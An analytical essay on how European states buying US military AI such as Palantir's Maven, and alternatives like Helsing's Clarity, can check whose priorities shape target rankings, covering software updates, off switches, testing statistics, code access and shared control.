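A software update might bring a policy change made in Washington to a system already running in Warsaw. Suppose the first version of a targeting program requires an officer to confirm each proposed target separately. The supplier's government then decides that speed matters more, and the second version lets the officer confirm fifty at once. A user state that installs the second version to fix a security flaw also gets the new default. If nobody compares the two versions, its officers may start confirming targets in bulk without their government having discussed the change.

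Poland's five-year contract will expire no earlier than November 2031, so it will span the 2028 American presidential election and nearly three years of the next administration. In that time, American policy could move back towards the European position or further from it.

A buyer could reduce the risk with a contract that requires the supplier to list every change to models, categories and default settings, and to deliver security fixes separately from other changes. The contract could also let the buyer run the old version while its staff repeat their tests. Neither Weeks nor Warsaw Business Journal mentions such terms in the Polish contract.

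ICDS does not identify an exported system that has changed in this way. Its argument is still a reason to check updates from any supplier whose government can change its mind, including a European one.

### An off switch is a different problem

Much of the public argument about Maven has been about access and control. The Polish ministry says the software will run on the armed forces' own closed infrastructure, and that Palantir will have no access to the data, the encryption keys or the system. According to Warsaw Business Journal, the ministry also says that Polish intelligence services vetted the software and that nobody can shut it down remotely. *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports a similar claim by Palantir that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's version.

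These assurances are plausible for a system on a closed network, since a command sent from abroad could not reach it. Any shutdown mechanism would have to be in the software already, such as a licence that expires on a set date. The intelligence services could look for such a mechanism, and protesters in Poland have also demanded an independent audit.

Whether anyone can switch a system off doesn't determine whose priorities its rankings reflect. A system that nobody can switch off could still rank threats as the Pentagon would rather than as Poland would. Disconnecting Saturn from every outside network would show whether it depends on a foreign server, but it wouldn't show whose priorities shape its rankings, because the rankings come from models and settings already inside it.

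One advantage of the closed network is that the supplier can't change a model unless Poland installs the change. But a system that receives no updates falls behind, so a supplier's government could still apply pressure, though more slowly, by withholding new models. An ally might then keep Maven running but be unable to get the latest model for it. Access to new models already depends on Washington. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government had swung between export controls and wider access, and in July 2026 was deciding which allies could use models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws.

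Control over data does not change the rankings. Polskie Radio reports concerns that the US Cloud Act could expose data from Britain's National Health Service to US authorities. Palantir replies that it only processes the data and that the health service still owns them. Poland's decision to hold its own keys offers more protection than a statement about ownership.

Palantir's main answer to its European critics is that its product works. On the day of the Polish signing, its chief executive, Alex Karp, accused Europe's innovation policy officials of lacking either competence or the will to make hard decisions (Oren, 2026, *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*). Alexus Grynkewich, the US Air Force general who commands NATO's forces, told Reuters that he had found nothing else that could make sense of such varied data as flexibly. Both men have an interest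 in Maven's success, but The Jerusalem Post reports that some European officials also see no European system of equal scale and experience.

According to InternetUA, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, who heads the German army, wants to know who will train the AI systems, how to protect the data, and whether different platforms can work together.

### Seven remedies

A government that wants its own priorities to guide a partner's system has several options, most of which it can combine.

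| Remedy | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on national scenarios | Rankings that differ from those of the state's own staff | Subjects nobody thought to test, and later changes |
| Local thresholds and instructions | Differences the state already knows about | Objects and reports that an earlier step removed |
| National fine-tuning | Answers on the subjects in the new examples | Other subjects, and the platform's own settings |
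| A second model from another supplier | Cases in which the two models disagree | Mistakes and leanings that both share |
| Access to code and data records | Filters, categories, default settings and the origin of the data | Most preferences held in a model's weights |
| Shared multinational control | Changes that one government would make alone | Priorities that most members hold, or that a small member lacks the staff to contest |
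| Building a national system | Categories, objectives and the timing of updates | Leanings in the foreign models or web text it starts from |

Tests are the natural first step because they need no access to code and show whether the other remedies are necessary. The number of scenarios needed depends on how strong a leaning the state wants to detect. Suppose its staff write scenarios in which launchers and guns deserve first place equally often. If the model puts launchers first in 70% of them, about 50 scenarios would give the state an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% limit for false positives. If the model puts launchers first in only 60%, the state would need about 200. The scenarios have to differ, since asking one question 200 times shows only how the model answers that question.

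A small ministry could share this work with allies. The Polish defence ministry's AI strategy, published on gov.pl, proposes working with allies to reduce the cost of specialised skills in developing and testing AI, including the ability to detect anomalies and unauthorised interference in how a system works. That ability would help against an enemy who tampers with a model. It might not reveal a supplier's priority, which can come from authorised design and appear in every answer, so that no single answer looks anomalous. The allies would also need to compare the model's rankings with their own staff's. Each would have to write at least some of the test scenarios itself, because a shared set could leave out the one harbour that matters to a coastal state.

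A state can change thresholds and instructions with little effort and reverse the changes in minutes. In Elbaum and Panter's wargame, one instruction cut a model's escalation score by more than half. But an instruction affects only the language model. If the image-recognition software has no category for coastal guns, telling the language model to look for guns will not add them to the data. A lower threshold also cannot recover a radar echo that a ship discarded before sending its tracks over Link 16.

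Fine-tuning changes the model itself but takes more work. Poland could fine-tune an open-weight model on its own closed network without showing anyone its training examples, whereas a proprietary model would require the developer's help. The state would have to repeat the work for each new model. If Saturn's language model changed once a year, a five-year contract would mean five rounds of training and testing. Singapore's SEA-LION shows that a government can sustain such a programme, but not whether the training changes a model's answers about disputes between states.

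A second model can point officers to cases that need a closer look. How many errors it catches depends on how often both models make the same ones. Suppose each of two models puts a pair of threats in the wrong order in 20 of 100 cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4 cases, so comparing them would expose 16 of the first model's 20 errors. If the correlation between their errors were 0.65, the figure Kim and colleagues estimated for models that rated résumés, both would be wrong in about 14 cases:

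100 × (0.2² + 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 14.4

The comparison would then expose only about 6 of the 20 errors. It would also flag about 6 cases that the first model got right, so officers would review about 11 cases in total (the counts are rounded). That may still be worthwhile. France plans to use several suppliers for Arcadia, but this will allow such comparisons only if some of the suppliers' models do the same job.

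### Drone software that other states can't fully inspect

If a state can read all of a system's code, it can see how the system filters and sorts data. The Government Reference Architecture, new American software for operating drones, shows how that access can fall short. On paper, it is open-source and works with drones from different manufacturers. Users can add their own algorithms, connect new sensors and weapons, or reprogram a drone for another task. This would suit the coastal state, which could install its own gun detector without building a drone.

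ECFR reports that, in practice, the US Air Force remains the software's custodian and manages its integration, updates and distribution. System developers at two European drone manufacturers told ECFR that they had not received the source code for substantial parts of the software. A government that adopted the software as delivered could not verify exactly what it enables on its drones or freely adapt it to its needs.

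A hidden section of code could matter even if everything the state added worked perfectly. Suppose an undisclosed rule divides the drone's computing time, sending four of every five images to a missile detector and the fifth to the state's own gun detector. If a gun were visible in only one image, there would be an 80% chance that the gun detector never received it. The state's engineers could read every line of their own program without finding a fault, but they could discover the problem by flying the drone over guns whose positions they knew. Practical tests can therefore partly make up for missing code. ECFR does not report that the American software contains such a rule.

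Interviews with two manufacturers are limited evidence, and European drone makers have a commercial interest in access to the code. ECFR's article includes no reply from the Air Force. An armed force also has security reasons to withhold code, since an enemy who obtained it could search it for weaknesses. But an ally still has to decide whether to trust the parts it can't inspect.

US arms export rules apply to some elements of the architecture. They could restrict exports of European drones built on it, or complicate joint work with countries outside NATO. ECFR also asks what would happen if Europeans wanted to use such drones in an operation that Washington opposed, and points to the limits on Ukraine's use of Storm Shadow missiles. This control is overt, and a user state would remain subject to it even with access to all the code.

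Complete code would also leave out most of what a trained model has learned, which is stored in its weights. Data records would be more help to a buyer deciding what to test. A useful record would list the categories, where and when the supplier collected the examples, and who labelled them, and would include the labelling instructions. If it showed 50,000 images of launchers and 200 of coastal guns, the state would know to test the model on coastal guns first.

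### Shared control and European systems

ECFR proposes opening NATO's common software so that every participating government can read the source code. An independent multinational authority would certify, manage and distribute the software. ECFR's example is the Linux operating system, which many companies use and adapt while a foundation looks after its core. If Washington refused, ECFR would have the EU build its own architecture with Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine.

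Under such an authority, the US Air Force could not change a default setting for everyone by itself. The members would still have to agree on the defaults, and they might all accept an American one, as they did with the definition of a centre of gravity. The authority could avoid part of this problem by certifying software with no default ranking, so that each state has to supply its own. That would mean more work for the smallest members, which might copy a larger ally's settings, though they would know they had done so.

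European products raise the same questions as Maven. In November 2026 the Munich company Helsing introduced Clarity, which searches large amounts of data for military forces, installations and positions and prepares the results for attacks with a suitable weapon, according to *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* that it runs hundreds of AI agents on the customer's own servers. Palantir has agreed to a similar arrangement in Poland, so server location does little to distinguish the two products. To the coastal state, Clarity would be another foreign company's system, with categories and rankings that its officers had not chosen.

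Germany would have more influence over Clarity than over Maven, because Helsing is based there and would want the Bundeswehr as a customer. A European supplier would also be subject to European law. These are good reasons for Germany to prefer Clarity, but they apply less to a smaller ally with little business to offer. A European platform could also run on American or Chinese language models, in which case the buyer would have changed platforms but would still depend on a foreign model. ICDS therefore argues that Europeans need to be able to use AI, especially advanced models, in defence without the United States, and calls for an entire European AI ecosystem.

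Poland is buying foreign military AI while developing its own. It already has a special unit for this work, and the government plans to spend billions of zlotys to speed up work on a Polish ecosystem, according to Spider's Web's *Wojsko Polskie zbuduje własny system obronny. Odetnie się od zagranicznych sieci* (2026). The two programmes could help each other. A national model weaker than Saturn's could still serve as a comparison, and Polish engineers who learn to build models will be better at testing foreign ones. Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, warns that the Palantir contract could instead deepen dependence on the United States and weaken the prospects of European alternatives.

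### What refusal costs

Poland's contract shows the price of accepting Maven, but no comparable figure for refusing it is public. ECFR says that a parallel European architecture would be expensive and that giving up control over such software could cost more still, but it doesn't estimate either cost. Poland's planned spending on its own AI will cover much more than a replacement for Saturn, so comparing it with the contract price does not show which choice is cheaper.

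The delay is easier to estimate. France plans to award at least some of the contracts for Arcadia by the end of 2026 and to have a version ready for field use by mid-2027. Germany aims to deploy its platform from 2027. A person familiar with the German plans told Reuters that the shortlisted systems would not match Palantir's but should meet about 80% of the armed forces' needs within a year. Germany can wait for the remaining 20% if it is a convenient way of preparing briefings, but if it is the ability to combine radar and satellite data quickly, lacking it might do more harm in a war than a ranking that reflects American priorities.

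A state near Russia may therefore reasonably accept a proven system that a state farther away declines. The nearer state would still gain from testing the system, and early use would give it evidence for the tests. Its officers could record each time they changed Maven's order of targets, and why. After a year, the record might show that they moved coastal guns up far more often than down, a pattern that a test designed in advance could have missed.

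Refusing can also make it harder to work with allies. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that the alliance's advantage will come from integrating AI across its shared digital infrastructure. A state that stays outside Maven has to connect its own system to it, and each connection costs money and can fail. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch minister for arms procurement, told Reuters that Europe has plenty of knowledge about AI and decision-making but it is "very fragmented". If France, Germany and the Netherlands each build a different system, those systems could be incompatible with one another and with the one at NATO's headquarters.

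Allies can avoid this loss because they can share data without using the same platform. The Bundeswehr and some NATO bodies already use SitaWare, command software from the Danish company Systematic, alongside the alliance's other systems. The allies need a common format for the data they exchange, and what that format includes affects how much of a partner's judgement comes with the data.

The German brigade in Lithuania may be an early test. InternetUA reports that Helsing has offered to deliver a first version of Clarity to the brigade within months, while NATO's headquarters uses Maven and neighbouring Poland is preparing to use it. If the systems exchange only the type, position and time of each sighting, the brigade can receive everything its allies have found and rank the targets itself. If Maven also sends a priority score for each target, someone on the German side will have to decide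 whether Clarity should display the score, ignore it or use it in the ranking.
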